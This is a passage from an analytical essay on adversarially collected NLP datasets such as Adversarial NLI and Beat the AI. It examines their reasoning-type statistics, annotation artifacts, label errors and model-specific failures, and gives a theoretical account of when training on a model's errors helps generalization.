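*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) is the most detailed study of adversarial text. A linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development examples in *Adversarial NLI*, using 40 tags for kinds of reasoning and applying a tag only if that reasoning helps determine the example's label. A second expert tagged 200 of the examples, and the two agreed on the broad tags 92% of the time.

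| Share of examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic (negation, comparison, word meaning and so on) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference (who or what a phrase refers to) | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky (word order, implication, wordplay) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning from outside knowledge or plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

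The share of numerical examples seems to have fallen because retraining the model forced workers to try something else, as dynamic collection is meant to do. The smaller samples that Nie and colleagues labeled show a similar fall, to 17% in the third round.

The fuller count makes that story doubtful. The drop between the first two rounds is only 2.3 points, about what chance would produce with 1,000 or so examples per round. The first two rounds used the opening lines of Wikipedia articles, which are full of dates, while the third added news, fiction, how-to guides and other text. Williams and colleagues report that 39.7% of the Wikipedia examples were numerical, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to guides and 3.5% for fiction.

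If the Wikipedia figure covers all three rounds, as it appears to, about 40% of the third round's Wikipedia examples must have been numerical, much as in earlier rounds. The fall in numerical examples would then come almost entirely from the new sources, with no sign that retraining had discouraged workers from using numbers. The ten-point rise in basic reasoning between the first two rounds is better evidence of an effect of retraining, because both rounds used Wikipedia and the rise is much larger than chance would explain. But the model also changed from BERT to RoBERTa between those rounds, so retraining isn't the only possible cause.

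Nobody labeled a standard dataset the same way, so these figures can't show how adversarial inference examples differ from ordinary ones. Williams and colleagues did compare simpler properties, such as sentence length, and found the adversarial data fairly similar to MultiNLI and quite different from SNLI. That fits the transfer results, in which RoBERTa trained on adversarial data alone lost more on SNLI than on MultiNLI.

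### Longer sentences and slightly weaker artifacts

The twenty-round experiment allows a direct comparison with standard text. Wallace and colleagues measured all three groups' hypotheses after cutting the larger datasets to the size of the smallest. They used two labels, merging neutral and contradiction into "not entailed".

| | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per hypothesis | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
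| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Syntactic complexity | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of all hypotheses that are not entailed | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Share entailed when over 90% of words overlap | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

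Syntactic complexity here is the average number of left-hand branches on the path from the root of a sentence's parse tree to each word. It rose from round to round in the dynamic group and stayed roughly level in the other two. In the last round, for example, a standard worker wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret, and a dynamic worker wrote that he had at least nine uncles and aunts.

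Length alone could explain why dynamic examples look more varied than standard ones, since longer text nearly always adds new word combinations. Dynamic hypotheses contain 10% more distinct two-word sequences than the same number of standard hypotheses, but they are also about 20% longer and contain about 22% more two-word sequences in total.

The similarity score uses BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, to compare each hypothesis with the most similar other hypothesis in its group. By this measure, the dynamic examples are slightly less similar to one another than the standard ones are, and the static examples are slightly more similar.

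The drop in artifacts also has to be corrected for label balance. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 5.7 points lower on dynamic data than on standard data, but always guessing "not entailed" would also score lower, at 54.6% instead of 58.5%. The classifier scored above that baseline by 16.9 points on standard data, 13.0 on static data and 15.1 on dynamic data. The adversarial groups still have fewer clues in the hypothesis, but the improvement is small, and retraining the model did not increase it.

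The same correction strengthens the word-overlap result. When nearly all of a hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise, standard hypotheses were entailed 12.7 points more often than the group's average. The difference was 5.5 points in the static group and only 1.9 points in the dynamic group, where workers faced a retrained model.

Yet the model trained on their data did no better on HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap. About 7,000 examples in which overlap barely predicts the label may be too few to undo a habit learned from hundreds of thousands in which it is a strong predictor. The premises in their data were also whole paragraphs, while HANS uses single sentences.

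Static data had fewer artifacts than standard data but was about as repetitive, so the reduction in artifacts could explain why models trained on it did better on the expert test set. Dynamic data had no fewer hypothesis-only clues than static data, so its further advantage more likely comes from less repetition or more complex sentences. These explanations are little more than guesses, since there are only three datasets to compare.

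### Selecting mistakes also selects bad labels

Selecting questions that fooled a model also selects for questions with wrong or missing answers, even if the workers are no more careless than usual.

Suppose workers write 1,000 questions and 100 of them are invalid, because the marked answer is wrong or the passage doesn't contain an answer. The model is marked wrong on 90 of the invalid questions and 180 of the 900 valid ones. Invalid questions then make up a third of the 270 that fooled the model, although they were only a tenth of the original questions. If a stronger model misses only 45 valid questions but still misses 90 invalid ones, 135 questions fool it, and two-thirds of those are invalid.

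*Beat the AI* shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three other people tried to answer each validation and test question, and the question counted as answerable if at least one of them matched the writer's answer. Of the questions written against BiDAF, 88% were answerable, compared with 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa.

Multiplying the unanswerable share by the workers' success rate against each model shows that about 7% of all attempts produced an unanswerable question, whichever model the workers faced (7.2%, 6.9% and 7.6%). Stronger models seem to have raised the share of bad questions mainly by answering more of the good ones, much as in the invented example. The calculation assumes that the validation and test questions are typical of the rest, and some of the "unanswerable" questions were probably valid but hard.

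The problem could be worse in the 2021 trial, where only about 27% of the questions written against BERT fooled it. If 7% of those questions were invalid and nearly all the invalid ones counted as fooling BERT, they would make up about a quarter of the questions that counted as fooling it. This is a rough guess because the 7% error rate comes from another project with stricter screening. The trial's checks covered only about a fifth of the questions, so they would catch careless writers but miss occasional mistakes by careful ones.

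Some questions were technically valid but not very useful. One worker asked for the number one less than the largest number in the passage, despite instructions not to ask about the text itself. Validators removed most questions like this, but a few remain in the data.

Invalid questions may well explain the extra harm done by the filter, since the fooling set would contain more of them than the random adversarial set. They probably explain less of the decline in *Beat the AI*. The share of unanswerable questions rose by only about five percentage points between the BiDAF and RoBERTa sets, while RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD fell by eight points. Such a small increase in bad labels would not normally lower F1 that much.

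Checking every example works fairly well. The *Adversarial NLI* development sets contain only verified examples, and the expert who labeled them disagreed with the existing label on 3.3%, 2.5% and 2.2% of examples in the three rounds, respectively. The training sets were checked less thoroughly.

Even a verified label can depend on information missing from the text. In one example, the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, because a 1978 film and its 2004 remake share the name. Other people agreed with the writer in 2019 that the premise entailed this, but the premise doesn't give the current year, and the hypothesis was true only that year.

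### Mistakes of a single model

Some examples fool a model only because of chance features of its training run. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their models ten times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and tested the retrained models on validation questions that the original had failed.

| Model | Original, exact match | Retrained, exact match | People, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
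| BiDAF | 0.0 | 10.7 | 63.0 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 19.7 | 59.2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 15.7 | 58.1 |

A retrained BERT answered about one in five of these questions exactly right, a third of the human rate. BERT's design did not make the questions difficult. Similarly, in the trial, a BERT trained on half as many searches scored 8.4 on the fooling test, where the original scored zero.

Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for measuring improvement. If a BERT trained on new adversarial data scores 20 on questions that fooled the original, the new data may not have improved it at all. These accidental failures are probably harmless as training data, since many are ordinary questions the model happened to miss. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models together as the adversary, so that a worker has to find a weakness the models share. Nie and colleagues did this in their second and third rounds.

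Other mistakes are specific to a type of model and persist after retraining. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa had a higher F1 than BERT on the questions written against BERT (65.1 to 62.2), while BERT had a higher F1 on the questions written against RoBERTa (54.2 to 52.7).

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this bias with 18 models. Most of their experiments filtered existing test sets instead of using newly written examples. They trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representations and removed the examples those classifiers usually got right. The remaining examples were difficult for every model. On MultiNLI, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

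Each filtered test was hardest for the model used to filter it. Nearly every model fell several places in the rankings on a test filtered with itself, and none rose. Human annotators had also agreed less on the examples that remained after filtering with stronger models. These examples may be mislabeled, ambiguous or just hard, and we can't tell which from a single accuracy score.

Human-written adversarial sets provide similar but more limited evidence. On the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored near chance, but RoBERTa, the model that writers tried to fool in both rounds, scored clearly below chance. Phang and colleagues could test only two models that human writers had tried to fool, and they drew no firm conclusion.

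Gains on adversarial tests are therefore more trustworthy when the model being tested was not the adversary, as with RoBERTa in the 2021 trial's comparison that used BERT as the adversary.

### Hard for models or just badly written?

As models get stronger, good adversarial questions become harder to write, and writers are more tempted to settle for bad ones. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) had people write trivia questions while seeing live answers from several models. Of 399 questions, 184 went on to a competition between eight human teams and four systems, including ChatGPT.

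| | No system answered | At least one system answered |
|---|---|---|
| No human team answered | 73 | 8 |
| At least one human team answered | 90 | 13 |

All the systems failed on 163 questions, and every human team also failed on 73 of them. By the usual standard, all 163 count as successes for the writers. Some were vague or subjective, such as a question about what piece of clothing people wear underneath a shirt. Trivia experts wrote acceptable questions more often than college students did, with 57% of the experts' questions judged acceptable compared with 38% of the students'.

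A question can be well written even if nobody answers it correctly. Humans and machines both struggled to name the color Real Madrid wore in the 2017 Champions League final, although the question has a clear answer (purple). Obscure and ambiguous questions can both get few correct answers, so counting correct answers isn't enough to tell them apart.

A later metric, AdvScore, tries to do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, estimate a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and discriminability γ for each question. The chance of a correct answer is:

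P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

Discriminability (γ) measures how much skill affects the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a question has difficulty 0, a skilled person has skill 1 and a model has skill −1. With γ = 1, the person answers correctly 73% of the time and the model 27%, a margin of 46 points. With γ = 0.1, the figures are about 52% and 48%. A question such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" should have a low γ, because knowing more doesn't tell anyone whether the writer meant the state or the country. Its margin is therefore small, even if models often answer it incorrectly.

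AdvScore starts from this margin between skilled people and skilled models, then adjusts it:

AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement among experts) × (1 + discriminability bonus)

The disagreement term is meant to penalize ambiguous questions, but it has little effect. Its average was between 0.01 and 0.11 in the four datasets tested, enough to lower a score by about 10% at most. The formula also calculates disagreement from the fitted probabilities. If γ is near zero, every expert has about a 50% chance of being right, so the measured disagreement is near zero too. In practice, ambiguous questions don't score well because their margin is small.

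The four datasets still have clearly different scores. AdvQA, built from the trivia competition, scored 0.31, and an older set of adversarial quiz questions scored 0.13. The other two scored −0.07 and −0.21, so they are now easier for models than for people. AdvQA scored highest partly because experts edited and filtered its questions. The same researchers also designed both the dataset and the metric. The newest models tested date from 2024, so today's models would probably lower all four scores.

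A similar test could filter training data better by keeping only questions that a model gets wrong and skilled people reliably answer correctly. Sung and colleagues collected 1,839 human responses for AdvQA's 182 questions, about ten each. At that rate, the 11,330 fooling questions in the trial's BERT training set would need more than 110,000 responses, which would be expensive. Two or three checks per question would be far cheaper and would probably catch most of the invalid questions.

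## When training on a model's errors should help on other data

Adversarial collection shifts training data from inputs a model already handles toward inputs it gets wrong. In theory, this should help on a new test set that contains enough of those harder inputs and hurt on one that doesn't. This theory predicts the direction of most of the results so far, but it can't explain why RoBERTa did worse when trained on existing data plus questions that had fooled BERT. The added questions must have done harm themselves, for instance by having wrong answers or teaching the model a new shortcut.

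### Covariate shift is not enough

Any theory of generalization must assume some link between the training data and the test data. The usual assumption is covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input doesn't. If Q is the training distribution and P the test distribution, then P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every input x, while P(x) and Q(x) may differ. Kaushik and colleagues point out that language researchers usually rely on this assumption without stating it, and that it doesn't hold in general. In question answering, it fails if annotators mark "1969" as the answer in one dataset but would mark "July 20, 1969" in another, and training on harder questions won't help a model predict which convention the next dataset uses.

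Even when covariate shift holds, it guarantees very little about how a model will do on the test data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with points evenly spaced along a line. The training data are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the test data are the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. Each point's label is fixed, so covariate shift holds, and the two sets span almost the same range. Yet a model that learns to answer 0 everywhere is perfect in training and wrong on nearly every test point.

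Their general proof uses two possible worlds with the same training data and unlabeled test inputs but opposite correct test labels. Whatever a learner predicts, its error rates in the two worlds add to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Learning is guaranteed to succeed if the training and test inputs are similar and some single model of the chosen type does well on both. Assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that guarantees under covariate shift require strong prior knowledge or impractically large training samples.

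Ben-David and colleagues also studied giving more weight to training examples that look like the test inputs, a remedy that resembles adversarial collection. They built two tasks that differ only in the labels of the test inputs. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. Adversarial collection gives more weight to a model's errors without using the test inputs, so there is even less basis for guaranteeing that it will work, and whether it does depends on the data.

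### A model with two regions

A simple model can still make useful predictions. Suppose inputs fall into regions, such as questions about names and questions that need arithmetic, and that the error in each region falls as the number of training examples from that region grows. The test error is then

test error = Σ (region's share of the test × error in that region)

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) use the same sum in *Representation Matters* to study how many training examples to collect from each group in a population.

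In an invented example with a budget of 10,000 training examples, the error rate is 10/√n in an easy region and 20/√n in a hard one, where n is the number of training examples from that region. Standard workers write 9,000 easy examples and 1,000 hard ones, and adversarial workers write 5,000 of each.

| Error rate | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Hard inputs | 63.2% | 28.3% |
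| Test with 5% hard inputs | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| Test with 50% hard inputs | 36.9% | 21.2% |

Compared with standard data, training on adversarial data lowers scores by 3.6 points on easy inputs and raises them by 35 on hard ones, so the two kinds of data give equal overall scores when about 9% of the test is hard. When 5% is hard, standard data gives a score about 1.7 points higher, and when half is hard, adversarial data gives a score about 16 points higher.

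The break-even point is slightly below 10%, the share of hard examples in the standard data. So the adversarial set has slightly lower error even on a test with the standard mix (15.6% compared with 15.8%). Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if examples are equally informative in every group, the training set with the lowest overall error overrepresents the small groups. In this example, the best training set for a test with 5% hard inputs has about 18% hard examples.

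Slightly overrepresenting a model's errors in the training data can therefore help on ordinary tests, but heavily overrepresenting them hurts. Discarding every example the model got right skews the data further. With 1,000 easy examples and 9,000 hard ones, error would be 31% on the test with 5% hard inputs. The randomized trial produced the same ranking on the MRQA sets, with standard questions first, the random adversarial set second, and the fooling set well behind.

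### What the two-region model leaves out

Rolf and colleagues use a fuller formula for the error in group g:

error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total number, while σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. The τ term accounts for what a model learns about one group from examples of the others, and δ is error that no amount of data removes. The two-region example uses only the first term, with p = ½, as if each region had its own model. The other two terms are the same for any two training sets of equal size, so they don't affect which set does better. But if most of what a model learns carries over between regions, the first term is small and so is the difference in error between the two sets.

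The simple version can't produce the crossing accuracy curves of the twenty-round NLI experiment. When every region's error falls as 1/√n and the mix stays fixed, all the errors shrink by the same factor, so the training set that gives higher accuracy at 1,000 examples still does at a million. The curves can cross only if one of these assumptions fails, for example because models learn the easy region faster than the hard one or because standard workers start to repeat themselves.

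A more serious problem is that extra examples never do harm in either version, because every term falls or stays level as data grows. Real training examples can evidently interfere with one another. In the trial, adding fooling questions to the original searches lowered RoBERTa's average on the MRQA sets, and even adding standard questions lowered its scores on four of the 12.

### A fair sample of errors

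The best theoretical case for training on errors comes from Shirali and colleagues, who assume that workers return a representative sample of a model's errors on the data that matters. Suppose every model is wrong on at most 1% of the mix it trains on. The first model trains on ordinary data. The second trains on an equal mix of ordinary data and the first model's errors, so it is wrong on at most 2% of those errors. The inputs that both models get wrong are therefore at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02%, of ordinary inputs.

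A third model trains on equal parts of ordinary data, the first model's errors and the second model's errors. By the same reasoning, the third and first models are both wrong on at most 0.03% of all inputs, and the third and second on at most 0.06%. A majority vote of the three is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens on at most 0.11% of inputs. More generally, if each model's error is ε, the vote's error is on the order of ε². Three rounds are enough to achieve this, and Shirali and colleagues show that later rounds do not necessarily improve on it.

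The crowdworker experiments differ from this ideal in two ways. They used one final model trained on the data instead of a vote among several models, and their workers submitted the errors that were easiest to find. A worker who discovers that a model can't subtract may write ten subtraction questions, even if hardly anyone asks them. The guarantee applies only to the distribution that the errors came from, so it gives no reason to expect gains on trivia or news.

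### Words that predict the label

Adversarial data might also help by weakening shortcuts, even if the number of examples from each region stays the same. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the clearest theory of this in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. The word "amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because it could be negated or sarcastic.

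People who write examples rarely produce such balanced data. Gardner and colleagues model their bias as rejection. Suppose a writer could produce 100 positive and 100 negative reviews containing "amazing", but drops half of the negative ones because they don't come naturally. The word is then positive in 100 of 150 reviews, or two-thirds. If the writer rejects a share r of the negative ones, the formula is:

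P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

More data from the same writers doesn't help, because the expected proportion stays the same and small biases become easier to detect. With r = 0.2, the word is positive 55.6% of the time. Over 100 occurrences that is hard to tell from an even split, but over 10,000 it is 11 standard errors away.

In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found many such mild correlations, including "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" and "near" with entailment. They then fed single words to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For the words most strongly linked to a label, the model gave that label a probability 8 to 15 points higher than it did for weakly linked words. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect could differ in full sentences, but the model had clearly learned more than obvious cues such as "nobody".

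Editing existing examples can remove these correlations, depending on how often the edits change the label. If two-thirds of the examples containing "amazing" are positive, and edits that keep the word flip a random half of the labels, half of the edited examples will be positive. If every edit flips the label, one-third will be positive, which reverses the correlation. Gardner and colleagues prove that flipping half the labels removes the correlations under strong independence assumptions, which they admit human edits won't satisfy.

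They also checked two sets of real edits. For yes/no questions, the median word had a label-change rate of 43%, and almost no word in the edited questions still had a detectable link to an answer. For film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the correlations looked about as strong as before. The sentiment trial by Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained on originals and reversed copies together, so any word left unchanged appeared equally often with both labels. This may explain why edited reviews clearly improved performance on outside text in that trial, despite the correlations that remained in the edited film reviews.

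### How fooling a model can create a new shortcut

Keeping only the examples that fool a model is also a form of rejection, and it can create correlations that weren't in the full set of examples people wrote. Suppose the model in the loop treats "not" as a sign that a hypothesis isn't entailed, and that among hypotheses containing "not", it misclassifies 40% of the entailed ones and 10% of the others. The table shows how the filter changes a set of 1,000 such hypotheses.

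| Entailed / not entailed, as written | Entailed / not entailed, after the filter | Entailed share after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 200 / 800 | 80 / 80 | 50% |
| 500 / 500 | 200 / 50 | 80% |
| 800 / 200 | 320 / 20 | 94% |

The filter cancels the bias only in the first row, where the writers still have the habit that the model learned from earlier writers. Adversarial workers are trying to break that habit. If they write balanced examples, the filter makes "not" a strong sign of entailment, and if they overcompensate, it makes "not" an even stronger one. In both cases, a model trained only on the filtered data would learn the opposite mistake.

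Adding the filtered examples to older data can offset the old bias if the amounts are about right. Retraining the model between rounds should also help, because workers have no reason to keep using "not" once the model stops relying on it. Using more writers helps less than it does in standard collection. Gardner and colleagues argue that different people's habits tend to cancel out if they are unrelated, but workers who all write against the same model have the same incentive.

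Using a model to select training examples can also reduce correlations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues studied SNLI examples that an earlier method had classed as "ambiguous" based on a model's behavior during training. After they balanced the labels, these examples had far fewer word-label correlations than a random sample of the same size. Earlier research had found that training on such examples improved generalization. However, the examples were selected from an existing pool, not written to exploit a model's weakness.

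The offensive-message experiment is the most plausible practical case of a new shortcut. Adversarial workers wrote only offensive messages, and the resulting classifier flagged more harmless comments. The theory applies less directly to extractive question answering, where the answer is a stretch of text rather than one of a fixed set of labels that a word could predict.

### Data chosen by one model and used by another

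A useful parallel is active learning, in which a model selects which existing texts people should label, usually those whose labels it predicts with the least confidence. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) quotes an early warning by Burr Settles that such a training set is "inherently tied to the model that was used to generate it". This matters to anyone who publishes a dataset, because datasets often outlast models.

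Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether data chosen by one type of model helps train another. They used three older types of text classifier on four datasets. Each classifier started with a small random sample and then repeatedly chose more texts to label, a method called active learning. The researchers trained all three classifiers on each resulting dataset and compared them with classifiers trained on the same number of random texts. Active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of cases when the same type of classifier chose the data and trained on it, but in only 37.5% when the types differed.

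In classifying sentences as subjective or objective, a recurrent network scored 86.7% when trained on randomly selected data, 87.6% on data it had selected itself, and 85.8% on data selected by a convolutional network. Most differences were similarly small. Active learning worked better for finding names in text, where it consistently beat random selection even when a different model had selected the data. So data selected by one model can help train another, but it is hard to predict when it will.

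If adversarial data worked the same way, the model in the loop should benefit the most. The NLI experiment by Wallace and colleagues partly fits this prediction, since ALBERT gained about half as many points from dynamic data as RoBERTa, the model in the loop, did. The question-answering trial doesn't. The table compares training on questions that had fooled BERT with training on standard questions.

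| Model trained | Change on three earlier adversarial sets | Change on 12 MRQA sets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (the model in the loop) | −0.8 | −9.8 |
| ELECTRA | −0.1 | −6.4 |
| RoBERTa | +8.5 | −5.9 |

All figures are changes in mean exact match. ELECTRA's may be unreliable because other ELECTRA rows in the trial's tables appear to contain copying errors. Still, BERT did worst on both kinds of test, the opposite of what one would expect from the active-learning results. So a mismatch between the model that selected the data and the model trained on it can't be the main reason that fooling questions did harm.

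Differences between the two methods could explain this. An active learner chooses only from existing text, which people then label without trying to fool a model. It selects examples on which its predictions are uncertain, while adversarial collection also includes examples the model gets wrong with high confidence, which brings in more mislabeled examples.

### Pretraining and existing data

The two-region example assumes the model has no earlier training. Every model in the main trials had already trained on large amounts of text, and many had also trained on examples of the same task. Both kinds of training should shrink the difference between adversarial and standard data, because another example improves a model less in a region it already handles well.

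In the table, the same 10,000 new examples go to a model with different starting points. Positive numbers mean that adversarial data is ahead.

| What the model already has | Gap, 5% hard test | Gap, 50% hard test | Break-even share of hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.7 | +15.7 | 9% |
| Pretraining worth 20,000 examples in each region | −0.4 | +0.3 | 28% |
| 20,000 ordinary examples, 10% of them hard | +0.1 | +6.1 | 4% |

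When pretraining covers both easy and hard inputs, it hardly matters whether the new data is adversarial or standard. Adding adversarial data to existing standard data keeps much of the gain on hard inputs without hurting performance on easy ones, because the standard data already covers them.

The results for the random adversarial set in the question-answering trial resemble the last row. When the researchers added the new questions to the original searches, the random set's disadvantage on the MRQA sets roughly halved, while its lead on the three adversarial sets shrank by only a point. The fooling set's results don't match that row, since its disadvantage on the MRQA sets was 5.9 points alone and still 5.5 when combined with the original searches.

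The flat MultiNLI scores in the twenty-round experiment are consistent with the same reasoning, since the starting model had already seen more than 943,000 NLI examples. If error falls as 1/√n, another 7,000 examples would produce a relative reduction of less than 0.4%, for instance from 10% to 9.96%, even if they were as useful as the old ones.

There was much more room for improvement on the ten paragraphs themselves, where ALBERT scored only 69.1% on the expert test set before training on any of the new data. Standard examples alone produced about five-sixths of the improvement that dynamic ones did, so the choice of collection method accounted for only about one-sixth of it.

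Pretraining doesn't shrink every effect, however. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more varied text than BERT, lost less on the MRQA sets, as expected, but gained far more on the adversarial ones. A strong model may be able to learn from hard questions that a weak model can't learn from. In the formula Rolf and colleagues use, the weak model would have a high δ in the hard region, so more examples there wouldn't help.

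### Predictions that separate the accounts

These accounts overlap, but they make some different predictions.

| If the main cause is | Then | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of regions | Adversarial data should help more as the share of hard inputs rises | Broadly true, including the gain on DROP |
| The mix of regions | Keeping only fooling questions should help further on hard tests | Mostly false for all three models |
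| The mix of regions | Adding fooling questions should not lower scores | False for RoBERTa |
| Fewer shortcuts | Scores on HANS should rise | No visible change |
| Dependence on the model in the loop | That model should gain the most | Partly true in NLI, false in question answering |
| Broad pretraining | Both losses and gains should be smaller | True for losses, false for gains |
| Wrong answers in the fooling set | Removing them should recover much of the loss | Untested |

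The region model explains the overall effect of adversarial writing well, but not the effect of the filter. Replacing the discarded questions with ones that fooled BERT lowered the average score on the earlier adversarial tests for all three models, by as much as 3.4 points for ELECTRA. If the discarded questions were simply easy, scores should have risen, so the filter must change more than the share of hard questions. The most likely explanation is that the fooling set contains wrong answers, but it could also contain questions that BERT missed by accident and that have little in common with other hard questions.

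The trial's data could help separate these explanations without any new crowd work. Researchers could split each MRQA set into questions that the original BERT answers correctly and questions it gets wrong, then compare RoBERTa models trained on the fooling and random adversarial sets. Models trained on the fooling set should do worse on the first group and better on the second if the mix of regions is the main cause, but worse on both if wrong answers are. Checking every answer in the fooling set and retraining on the valid ones would be a more direct test, but would require paying people to check 11,330 questions.
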